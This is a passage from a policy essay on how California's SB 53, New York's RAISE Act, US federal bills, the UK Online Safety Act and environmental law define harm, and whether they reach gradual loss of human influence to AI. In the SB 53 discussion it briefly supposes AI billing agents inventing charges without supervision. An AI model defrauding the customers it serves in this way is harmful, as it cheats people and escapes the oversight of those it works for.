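Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the act requires, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. SB 53 sets no separate penalty for causing a catastrophe and leaves that to other laws. Smaller frontier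 developers must report incidents too, but face no penalty under the act if they don't.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how developers have applied the definition, because incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

### The loss of "scheme, or course of conduct"

The definition was wider until late in the drafting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes that month's version of the bill, in which the harm had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and the casualty threshold was more than 100 people. The committee's amendments lowered the threshold to 50 but kept the quoted wording.

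A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the definition in a letter that the committee quotes. The coalition called the definition "contradictory" for listing a single incident as well as a scheme or course of conduct, and complained that this was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The charge of contradiction is weak, since the word "or" offers alternatives. But the coalition was right about the scope, because a course of conduct can last for years and its losses add up.

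The version of 5 September kept only the single incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for the hearing on 11 September, says that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes. The committee does not mention the deleted words, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that they were deleted because of the coalition's objection.

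The same round of amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also changed what developers had to report. In July, unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable even if no one was harmed. The committee had also added a duty to report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability. That duty, which would have applied even without an accident, is not in the final act.

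To keep its law current as AI changes, California requires its Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those terms determine who has duties under the law. The department doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets out the harms those duties are meant to prevent, so that definition could easily go unreviewed.

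### Ten billion dollars below the threshold

A made-up calculation shows how much the single-incident rule leaves out. Suppose that the five suppliers in the handover example provide AI billing agents to 4,000 firms, and that each firm's agent overcharges customers by $250,000 a year through small mistakes. Over ten years the customers lose

4,000 × $250,000 × 10 = $10 billion,

which is ten times the threshold in SB 53. But even if a court treated all the mistakes at one firm over the whole decade as a single incident, that incident would come to $2.5 million, or a quarter of one per cent of the threshold. If the losses from separate incidents are x₁, x₂ and so on, the test is whether the largest of them exceeds $1 billion. Their sum is irrelevant. Deaths work the same way: one avoidable death at each of 4,000 hospitals would be 4,000 deaths and no catastrophe.

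Under the July wording, a court could have added up the losses from one supplier's course of conduct. Each supplier serves 800 firms, so its agents account for $2 billion of the overcharging, twice the threshold. Honest mistakes would not have qualified, because the bill also required a dangerous capability. But if the agents had invented the charges with nobody supervising them, the July version could plausibly have applied, because a human who did the same would be committing theft by false pretence, which was on the list.

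The deletion therefore removed slow, repeated crimes from the law's scope. The July version did not cover lawful handovers either, so restoring the old phrase would help the customers in this calculation but would not address officials who can no longer run a ministry without AI.

SB 53 does not define "single incident", so how much the final wording excludes will also depend on how judges interpret the phrase. If one faulty software update reached all 4,000 firms on the same night, a judge might well count the resulting losses together, but ten years of unrelated billing errors would be much harder to describe as one incident. Insurers have long fought over similar wording. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether the destruction of the towers was one occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at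 stake.

### Why the drafters kept it narrow

The committee's staff knew about slower dangers. Both of their analyses warn of "systemic risks" with profound implications for labour displacement, inequality and democracy. The September analysis also follows the International AI Safety Report in dividing AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. SB 53's list of conduct draws on the first two categories but not the third, which includes disruption of the labour market and reliance on a few suppliers.

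Politics explains much of this. In 2024 the same state senator, Scott Wiener, got a much stronger bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. It would have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. It would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

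Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 recommended transparency and incident reporting. It also advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but it suits gradual disempowerment less well, because each new model may add only a little to a dependence that many models have created together.

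SB 53 followed much of this advice, and the narrower bill became law. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The bill's sponsors argued that it required little more of large companies than they already did voluntarily. A bill that also covered jobs and democracy would have had more opponents, and Newsom might have vetoed it, as he did SB 1047.

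A better argument than expediency is that a company can comply only with a duty it can measure. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice with a pathogen, and officials can count the dead after a disaster. No test before release could show how a model will affect a country's wage-tax revenue, which depends on decisions by thousands of employers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, found even the July bill too vague, complaining that evasion of human control was a "highly abstract" risk without clear technical criteria. By that standard, a duty to assess society's loss of influence would be far too vague to comply with.

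This is a strong argument against penalties for causing gradual disempowerment, but a weaker one for leaving the subject out of a transparency law, because some of the relevant facts are simple numbers. A large developer could report how many government offices, banks and news organisations use its models, or what share of its business customers run them without human review. Those figures would not prove that anyone had lost influence. But developers already try to estimate the chance of a biological attack, and these figures would be easier to produce.

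Newsom's veto message suggested a way to frame such a duty. He criticised SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system is used in high-risk settings or involved in critical decisions. A law based on that criticism would regulate AI according to where it is used, which is what matters in the handover example. SB 53 still selects companies by computing power, and adds a revenue test.

### New York's RAISE Act

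New York's legislature began with a broader definition. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve weapons of mass destruction or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. It did not have to come from a single incident, so a court could perhaps have added together the losses from many thefts by a model acting on its own.

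Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. It takes its definition of catastrophic risk, including the single-incident rule, from California, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. The amendments also removed the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

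The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. That is fair to a company facing a false accusation, but it would also help the five suppliers in the handover example, who can already blame one another.

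New York's law gives the state more room to gather information and revise its rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce some of the rules and can require developers to report or publish further information that would "facilitate safety and transparency". From 2028, the office's annual report must include any changes to the law it recommends, and the law does not list which topics these may cover. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it is unusually well placed to notice if they all come to depend on the same few models. But its new powers must serve the purposes of the act, and a developer could reasonably object that a question about dependence has nothing to do with catastrophic incidents.

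### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress put forward several stronger proposals in 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt a broader definition of harm.

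Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model if an evaluation found its capabilities dangerous, without waiting for an injury, although the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Approval before release is a poor way to control slow effects. The regulator examines one model before most customers have used it, but the ministries and employers in the handover example become dependent over the following ten years. All five suppliers could honestly pass the examination. The regulator could refuse approval because too many ministries already relied on AI, but only if Congress had made that a reason for refusal.

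The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, has several triggers. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies whether or not anything had gone wrong. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which again requires a harm, a victim and a company to blame. That liability would not cover the systems in the handover example, because they do what their makers intended.

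But the draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the powers in the three proposals, this one comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment, because officials could slow the whole process without proving that any particular handover was harmful. Ministries would have more time to notice that their clerks were retiring and to train new ones. They might not use the time that way, though, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

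Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill covers systems based on their capabilities, so its effect depends heavily on how broad the precursor list is. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, it would prevent many handovers to AI, but people would also lose what is useful about the banned systems. If courts read the list narrowly, the benefits ministry could go on replacing its clerks, because an AI system does not need to be superintelligent to decide a simple claim in a minute.

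## The UK Online Safety Act: harm to individuals, not to society

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks to their users. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government's first plan for the law, in 2019, covered damage to society and counted a threat to the country's way of life as a harm, but the final Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm to a person.

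### From "our way of life" to individuals

The plan appeared in the Online Harms White Paper, a statement of proposed legislation. Its definition of harm, as quoted by The Herald, covered anything online that hurt individual users, especially children, or that "threatens our way of life in the UK". The second category included undermining national security and "reducing trust and undermining our shared rights, responsibilities and opportunities to foster integration", so it could apply even if no individual was hurt. A regulator could at least have argued that it applied if public debate narrowed because AI wrote and ranked the news, as in the handover example.

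The white paper proposed a duty of care, which suited this definition badly. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, told a UK Parliament committee that the idea came from her research with the Carnegie UK Trust. In English law, people owe a duty of care to other people, who can be injured. A company can take reasonable care of its users, but it would struggle to know when it had done enough to protect the nation's trust.

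The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper: Full government response to the consultation* narrowed the definition of harmful content in December 2020. Content would now be harmful if it created a "reasonably foreseeable risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on individuals". The white paper had listed disinformation (deliberate falsehood) because it could harm both individuals and society. Under the new test, a false story about vaccines still counted because a reader who believed it might fall ill, but one that merely misled voters did not. The response added that "Ofcom should not be involved in decisions relating to political opinions or campaigning" by people in the UK acting within the law.

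Civil society groups warned the government that a duty on disinformation would threaten free expression, and companies wanted to know more exactly what they had to prevent. But many respondents also worried about public safety, national security and community cohesion. To address these worries, ministers offered an expert working group, media literacy work and transparency reports. In an emergency, Ofcom could also make companies report what they were doing about false information.

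### The draft bill and the committees

The UK government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) set separate duties for illegal content, content harmful to children and, on the largest services, legal content harmful to adults. To decide whether something was harmful to adults, a company had to consider its effect on an "adult of ordinary sensibilities". A lie about an election can deceive such a person without harming them psychologically.

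Two parliamentary committees objected. The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021), made up of MPs and peers, wanted Parliament to legislate against disinformation that aims to disrupt elections, either in this bill or in the Elections Bill it was already considering. It also proposed a code of practice on safe design. Clean Up the Internet, a group that campaigns against online abuse, pointed out that such a code could reduce some harms to society by addressing the features that spread falsehoods, such as recommendation algorithms, fake accounts and effortless mass sharing. The Commons culture committee, in *The Draft Online Safety Bill and the legal but harmful debate* (January 2022), named harms to democracy as a key omission.

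Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, mainly wanted a bill that would pass. When a peer pressed for quicker action on age checks at a UK Parliament hearing in November 2021, Dorries told the joint committee, "It is not the fix everything on the internet Bill." At the same hearing, John Nicolson, an MP, raised disinformation by reminding Dorries of a doctored video she had retweeted about the opposition leader, Keir Starmer. Dorries replied that one of her party's whips had posted it first, and that the retweet came down once someone pointed out the error.

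Nicolson's larger point was that the bill let the culture secretary direct Ofcom to change its codes of practice to reflect government policy, and that "somebody less benign" might hold the job one day. The exchange supports both sides of the argument, because senior politicians do spread political falsehoods, and a law against those falsehoods would have given one of those politicians influence over how Ofcom applied it.

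In its March 2022 reply to the joint committee, the UK government agreed that election disinformation was a risk to democracy but left the problem to other laws and bodies. The Elections Bill would require online campaign material to show who was behind it, and a Counter Disinformation Unit would alert platforms to false stories. These measures dealt with elections and identifiable falsehoods, and none of them gave anyone the job of watching for a slow, lawful change in how the public informs itself.

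### The removal of duties on legal content

In November 2022 Michelle Donelan, who had replaced Dorries, dropped the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. Opponents, many of them in the governing party, had argued that platforms would delete lawful speech to avoid fines. Dorries had told the committee that, before any law existed, a platform's algorithms had taken down a lawful video by the MP David Davis, and that it took a long time to reappear.

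The duties were milder than some of this criticism implied. The 2020 plan would have required companies to assess the risks from such content and publish how they would treat it, but they could still have left it up. Donelan replaced the duties with requirements that the largest services apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter certain material, such as posts that encourage self-harm.

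The government had already dropped harm to society from the bill two years earlier. The 2022 change also removed the duty to address lawful falsehoods that could harm adults who read them. Platforms could now largely set their own rules for content like the false vaccine story that ministers had used to illustrate harm to individuals.

### The definition in the Act

Section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines harm as "physical or psychological harm". The definition also covers cumulative harm, where "an individual" repeatedly encounters the same kind of content or encounters several kinds in combination, and indirect harm, where content leads people to hurt themselves or somebody else.

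Molly Russell's death shows why the cumulative rule matters. She died in 2017, aged 14, after Instagram and other services had shown her large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide. A coroner found in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death. It would have been hard to blame any single post or poster. Under section 234, the posts count together even if they came from different users or from an algorithm's recommendations, and the platform is responsible for the risk. The Act's requirements for a culprit and a cause are therefore fairly loose.

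It is much stricter about harm, because it adds up posts but not people. Write hᵢⱼ for the effect of post j on person i. Section 234 allows a regulator to consider

Hᵢ = hᵢ₁ + hᵢ₂ + hᵢ₃ + …

for each person, and to ask whether Hᵢ amounts to physical or psychological harm. The number of people harmed affects how serious the problem is. But if no single person's total is a harm, having more people does not create one.

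If a ranking system for political news changed the vote of one person in a hundred in a country with 30 million voters, it would change 300,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Each of those voters would have changed their mind, which is neither an injury nor an illness, so Hᵢ would be zero for each of them and the total would be zero. The FTC could add up Orkin's small overcharges because each customer had lost money. The ranking system instead harms a process that all the voters share, which Smuha calls societal harm.

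Even harm that meets the definition does not always create a duty. In July 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, false claims about the killer's identity spread online and riots followed. People were hurt, which is the kind of indirect harm that section 234 describes. But for adult users the Act's main safety duties cover only illegal content, and much of what spread was probably lawful. MLex's *Platforms fail to curb misinformation under UK Online Safety Act, report finds* (2025) reports that a parliamentary committee judged the Act inadequate against misinformation, partly because the Act does not deal with legal but harmful content or with algorithms that amplify it.

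The Act makes one important exception to its focus on individuals. Platforms must act against a list of priority offences, and some of these need no individual victim. One is foreign interference, which covers certain attempts to manipulate British politics on behalf of a foreign power. Parliament was therefore willing to protect the democratic process itself where it could point to a crime and a hostile state. The Act also requires Ofcom to have a committee on disinformation and misinformation, which grew out of the working group promised in 2020, but the committee can only advise.

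Most of the handover example falls outside the Act, regardless of harm. The ministries, banks and employers do not run social media platforms or search engines, and news publishers are exempt for what they publish on their own sites. The firms that rank the news may well have duties under the Act, but these concern illegal content and the protection of children, so ranking accurate, lawful articles does not breach them.

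### Whether Parliament should have kept harm to society

The white paper's wording supports the critics. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt minister reduces trust, and so does an effective opposition party. A regulator told to prevent the loss of trust would need a way to distinguish deserved distrust from undeserved distrust. Leaving that decision to companies creates a different problem. Lord Gilbert, a member of the joint committee, feared that if West Coast billionaires defined the breadth of political debate, they would treat many views on either side of a narrow range as extreme.

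Narrowing the definition of harm did not settle concerns about free expression. In *The UK government's full response to the Online Harms White Paper* (2020), Global Partners Digital found that the revised plan still posed serious risks to free expression. A year later, even the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2021) thought that questions about the bill's effect on speech remained open. A test based on injury to society would have worried these groups more than one based on injury to individuals.

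The case for including societal harm begins with the fact that a voter who checks every claim still has to live under the government that misled voters elect. That voter is affected whether or not the lie distressed the people who believed it, and most of them were probably content. A law that applies only when one of those believers suffers therefore misses the harm to other voters.

British election law has long accepted this argument. It is a crime to buy someone's vote, or to give them a free dinner to influence it, even though the voter gains, because the offence protects the election. The law also avoids the white paper's vagueness, because Parliament described the forbidden act instead of asking officials to detect a decline in democracy. But a specific offence like this requires someone to commit the forbidden act, so it would not help where the damage comes from many lawful choices.

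Duties to disclose information could come closer to addressing harm to society. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked its internal research, suggested requiring the company to publish its ten most viral posts each month. Such a list would let outsiders see what millions of people were reading without anyone having to rule on whether it was true or harmful. The strong free-expression objections to a duty to prevent harm to society, backed by fines, apply only weakly to a duty to show how a platform distributes attention. The Act provides for transparency reports from the largest services, and Parliament could have built more on them. The EU went further and required the largest platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse.

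### Ofcom and AI chatbots

The Act was not written with chatbots in mind, and whether it covers a chatbot depends on how people use the chatbot. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a "user-to-user service" as one where a user's content "may be encountered by another user", but a private conversation with a chatbot has only one user. Ofcom considers a chatbot outside the Act if people talk only to the chatbot, it does not search across several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

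This distinction mattered in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where other users could see the images, but it could not investigate images that people made in the standalone Grok app. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October. In September, Ofcom (2026) separately warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Both cases involve identifiable victims and criminal conduct.

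Ministers promised in February 2026 to close the gap, and on 8 December they opened a seven-week consultation on how to do it. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes the aim as making more chatbots protect children and families from illegal content. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the rules would extend to one-to-one chatbots, media generators and coding tools. This would bring many more companies under the Act but leave its definition of harm unchanged.

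Ofcom has also begun to study subtler effects. In November it published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, alongside research finding that eight in ten children and two thirds of adults in the UK used AI chatbots, some of them for companionship (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*). A user who grows dependent on a companion over hundreds of conversations might suffer the kind of cumulative psychological harm that section 234 covers. But if the new rules apply only to illegal content, they would do little for an adult harmed by lawful conversations.

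Parliament's science and technology committee wanted broader online safety legislation that would cover generative AI platforms, to protect citizens from the misinformation that AI helps to spread. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the government did not accept this. Under the proposals now open for consultation, if a chatbot nudged ten million adults towards the same party with lawful answers, its provider would therefore have no duty to stop it, or even to tell Ofcom.

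## Environmental law: damage that builds up from many small contributions

The Online Safety Act counts the combined effect of many posts on one person, but not small effects spread across many people. Environmental law had to go further, because pollution usually has many sources as well as many victims. One car's exhaust does no measurable harm to anyone, but the combined exhaust of all the cars in a city can shorten lives. Legislators and courts therefore let the law reach those who contributed to damage without being its sole cause, made officials consider the combined effects of separate projects, and let some people sue who had not been injured themselves. The United States has recently withdrawn some of these powers. The arguments for withdrawing them would apply at least as strongly to a law against the loss of human influence.

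### Lead in petrol

Under section 202(a)(1) of the US Clean Air Act, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set emission standards for new vehicles after making two findings, which the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains. The first is that some form of air pollution, in the statute's words, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. The second is that the vehicles' emissions "cause, or contribute to" that pollution.

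The word "contribute" means that cars need not be the only source of the pollution, or even the main one. The agency can also act before anyone falls ill, because the law uses the word "endanger". A less noticed phrase, "class or classes of new motor vehicles", makes the culprit a group. Officials assess all cars or all lorries together, so a carmaker can't avoid regulation by showing that its own models make no difference.

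Congress wrote "cause, or contribute" in 1965 but added "may reasonably be anticipated to" only in 1977, after a dispute about lead. In 1973 the EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. It acted under a neighbouring section on fuel additives, which then applied only to additives whose emissions "will endanger" health. The Ethyl Corporation and other makers of the additives argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm caused by lead from petrol alone. That would have been very hard, because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, and an ordinary blood test does not show where the lead came from.

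A federal appeals panel agreed with the manufacturers, but the full court upheld the order five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright held that endangering people means putting them at risk, so officials did not have to wait for proof of injury. He also held that they could consider lead from every source together, because he thought assessing petrol alone was about as useful as assessing only the fifteenth sleeping pill taken by someone who had already swallowed fourteen.

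Congress endorsed this reasoning in its 1977 wording. The order also worked. A national health survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the amount of lead in petrol. Lead was an easy case in one respect, because officials could measure the same substance in exhaust, in the air and in children's blood.

### Six per cent of the world's carbon dioxide

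Carbon dioxide harms people through a much longer chain of causes. In 1999 a group of 19 organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts, 11 other states and several other petitioners took it to court.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the agency argued that regulating American cars would make no real difference, because emissions from countries such as China and India would grow by more than the rules could save. Justice Stevens, writing for a five-to-four majority, replied that American transport had emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999. This was over 6% of the world total, and would have ranked third among countries, behind the European Union and China. Stevens also held that a measure can count as a remedy even if it only slows the damage, because agencies and legislatures usually deal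 with large problems one step at a time.

Massachusetts was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea, which gave it the concrete injury that US standing doctrine requires. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that the petition concerned only new cars, which produced a fraction of that 6%, and that nobody could trace the loss of a strip of beach to those cars.

The majority also held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Act. But it used the 6% figure to decide who could sue, and left the EPA to decide whether the gases endangered anyone.

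In December 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endangered public health and welfare, and that emissions from new motor vehicles contributed to the problem. In this endangerment finding, the agency treated six gases as a single pollutant and their concentration in the atmosphere as the pollution. It expected more deaths from heat, more ozone and more extreme weather, along with damage to farming, water supplies and coasts. American road vehicles had produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and about 23% of US emissions. Only China, Russia, India and the United States as a whole emitted more than those vehicles did.

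The officials admitted that 4.3% was less than they would normally require for local pollution. They accepted it because climate change has so many sources that each could otherwise wait for the rest, and wrote that contributors "must do their part". A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a law covers a source only if it produces more than a fraction t of the damage, and that n equal sources produce all of it. Each source's share is 1/n, so the law covers none of them once

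n ≥ 1/t.

With a threshold of 5%, twenty equal sources could cause all the damage and none would have any duties.

The outcome also depends on how the law groups the sources. No single employer in the handover example would reach a threshold, but a statute that treated employers as a class, as the Clean Air Act treats cars, would count their contributions together.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

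A federal appeals court upheld the endangerment finding in 2012, and the EPA based its vehicle standards on it until February 2026, when it withdrew both. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency concluded that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to issue either one. It had proposed to argue that the science was too uncertain, but the rescission does not rely on that argument.

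The EPA now argues mainly that "air pollution" means pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure. Carbon monoxide, for example, poisons the person who breathes it, and nitrogen oxides help form smog over a particular city. Greenhouse gases instead warm the planet, which changes the weather and raises the sea, and those changes then hurt people. The agency also argues that the 2009 finding in effect inserted a second "cause, or contribute" into the statute, and that Congress legislated against the background of proximate cause, the ordinary legal rule that harm can be too remote from someone's conduct to count. On this view, "contribute" lowers the share of the pollution that a source must account for, but does not let officials follow a longer chain of causes.

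The loss of human influence to AI would involve an even longer causal chain, from an employer buying software to a government having less reason to listen to voters. Unlike atmospheric processes, this chain involves people's free choices at every link.

The EPA also objects that the 2009 reading has no limit. Cars emit water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the same logic could require the agency to regulate water. The agency also invokes the major questions doctrine, and points out that in 1990 Congress added a separate title to the Clean Air Act to deal with the ozone layer, with its own findings and powers. It infers that Congress says so when it wants officials to act on a global problem.

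The EPA's last argument is that the standards are futile. It estimated that ending greenhouse gas emissions from all vehicles in the country, new and old, would lower the global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037°C and sea level by 1.4 centimetres. Measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. The agency halved its estimates for standards like those it adopted in 2024 and called the result trivial.

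The futility argument is the least convincing of these. A change can be real even if it is smaller than the normal variation in temperature, and the same comparison would excuse most countries. The majority in *Massachusetts* had also accepted a remedy that only slows the damage. The argument from exposure is stronger, because Congress plainly had smog in mind when it wrote the provision. But the Act's definition of "welfare" expressly includes effects on "weather" and "climate", so the agency has to read those words as referring to regional conditions. The agency must also answer the Supreme Court's 2007 statement that the agency has authority to regulate these gases from new vehicles. It replies that the Court was only interpreting the term "air pollutant". *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), discusses this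 tension as one of the repeal's legal vulnerabilities.

Economic estimates do not settle the dispute. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA found net benefits from adopting its standards in 2024, and that in 2026 it found net benefits from repealing them in three of four scenarios. The two analyses used different methods, and the later one left out the health effects of other pollutants.

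The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Harvard EELP lists challengers including 24 states, public health and environmental groups, an electric transport association, and eighteen young people. The Climate Litigation Database records that in May the young people asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the repeal while the case continued. The court refused on 5 October without deciding whether the repeal was lawful, according to their lawyers in Our Children's Trust's *Venner v. EPA*. The parties have yet to file their main arguments, and according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026), the case is almost certain to reach the Supreme Court.

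If the courts agree that the Act gives no such authority, Harvard EELP expects that future administrations could not use it to regulate greenhouse gases either. A legislature that wanted a regulator to act on gradual disempowerment would therefore do better to name it in a statute, as Congress named ozone depletion, than to rely on officials reading it into a phrase like "public welfare".

### Adding up separate projects

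Under the Clean Air Act, regulators add up the sources of one pollutant. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, covers environmental effects more broadly. Before a US federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or licensing a mine, it must write an environmental impact statement. An agency could easily have avoided this requirement by splitting a large project into small ones. If officials assess twenty logging roads separately, each may appear to do a forest little harm, even if the combined harm is significant.

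The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, closed this gap in 1978. Its regulations defined the cumulative impact of an action as its effect combined with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Such an impact could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

That describes the handover example almost exactly. Under a similar rule for AI, the benefits ministry would have to consider what its purchase added to those already made by the other ministries, banks, employers and newsrooms. Because an assessment punishes no one, nobody would have to decide who was to blame, and the fortieth employer would not be unfairly fined for doing what thirty-nine others had done.

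NEPA also lets an agency go ahead despite serious damage, as long as it describes that damage honestly. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the law prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. Private employers would not have to assess anything unless they needed a federal permit or federal money.

The Trump administration deleted the definition of cumulative effects in 2020 and told agencies to generally disregard effects that were remote in time or place or that came at the end of a long causal chain. It did so partly to reduce delay, since the Council had found that impact statements took four and a half years on average. The Biden administration restored the definition in 2022. In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the Council rescinded all its NEPA regulations, effective that April, which ended the government-wide definition. A few months earlier, an appeals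 court panel had said that the Council never had the power to issue binding rules. Agencies now follow their own procedures. NEPA still requires them to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of their proposals, but it does not define cumulative effects.

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court objected that the board had not properly examined the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an agency may focus on the project in front of it and need not assess separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that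 judges should defer to the agency's decision about how far its review should extend.

The ruling has much in its favor. The board regulates railways and could not have controlled the wells or the refineries, and opponents of useful projects had learned to delay them by finding one more effect to study. The ruling concerned projects that the railway would bring about, not damage that had already accumulated. But a ministry that preferred to assess only its own AI system could use the same reasoning to ignore everyone else's. If every agency did that, each report could be accurate, but none would show the country's growing dependence on AI.

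The European Union has kept cumulative assessment. Its directive on environmental impact assessment requires national authorities to consider other existing and approved projects when they decide whether a project needs an assessment. Ireland had exempted projects below certain sizes, including peat extraction. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had breached the directive. Small-scale peat cutting had become mechanised and much more intensive, and the country was steadily losing its bogs, but no peat project had ever been assessed. The size threshold left out damage that built up across small projects, much as the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 would leave out ten years of billing errors.

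### Who may sue on everyone's behalf

An impact assessment does little good if nobody can object when officials skip it. The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 United Nations treaty whose members are mainly European and Central Asian states. It lets people ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on plans and projects before a decision, and challenge certain decisions in court.

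The treaty lets each state set conditions on the right to go to court, so Smuha slightly overstates that right in describing it as open to all members of society without their having to show individual harm. The treaty's more practical innovation was to treat environmental organisations that meet national requirements as having enough of an interest to sue over projects such as power stations and motorways.

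In Germany, an environmental group challenged a permit for a coal-fired power station at Lünen, which it feared would damage protected habitats nearby. German law let such groups rely only on rules that protected individuals, but the habitat rules protected nature for everybody. In 2011 the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not exclude the group for this reason, because environmental organisations were best placed to enforce rules made in the general interest and the exclusion would have prevented them from doing so.

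The European Court of Human Rights faced a harder version of the problem in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves kill older women at a higher rate than most other people. But the European Convention on Human Rights lets people bring cases only as victims of a violation, not simply in the public interest, and climate change affects everyone to some degree.

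The judges set a demanding test for individuals, who had to show that climate change exposed them to unusually severe effects and that they had a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met this test, so the court would not hear their separate complaints. It did hear the association's complaint, because the association existed to defend people against the threat of climate change and could genuinely represent them. The association did not have to show that any of its members would have passed the individual test.

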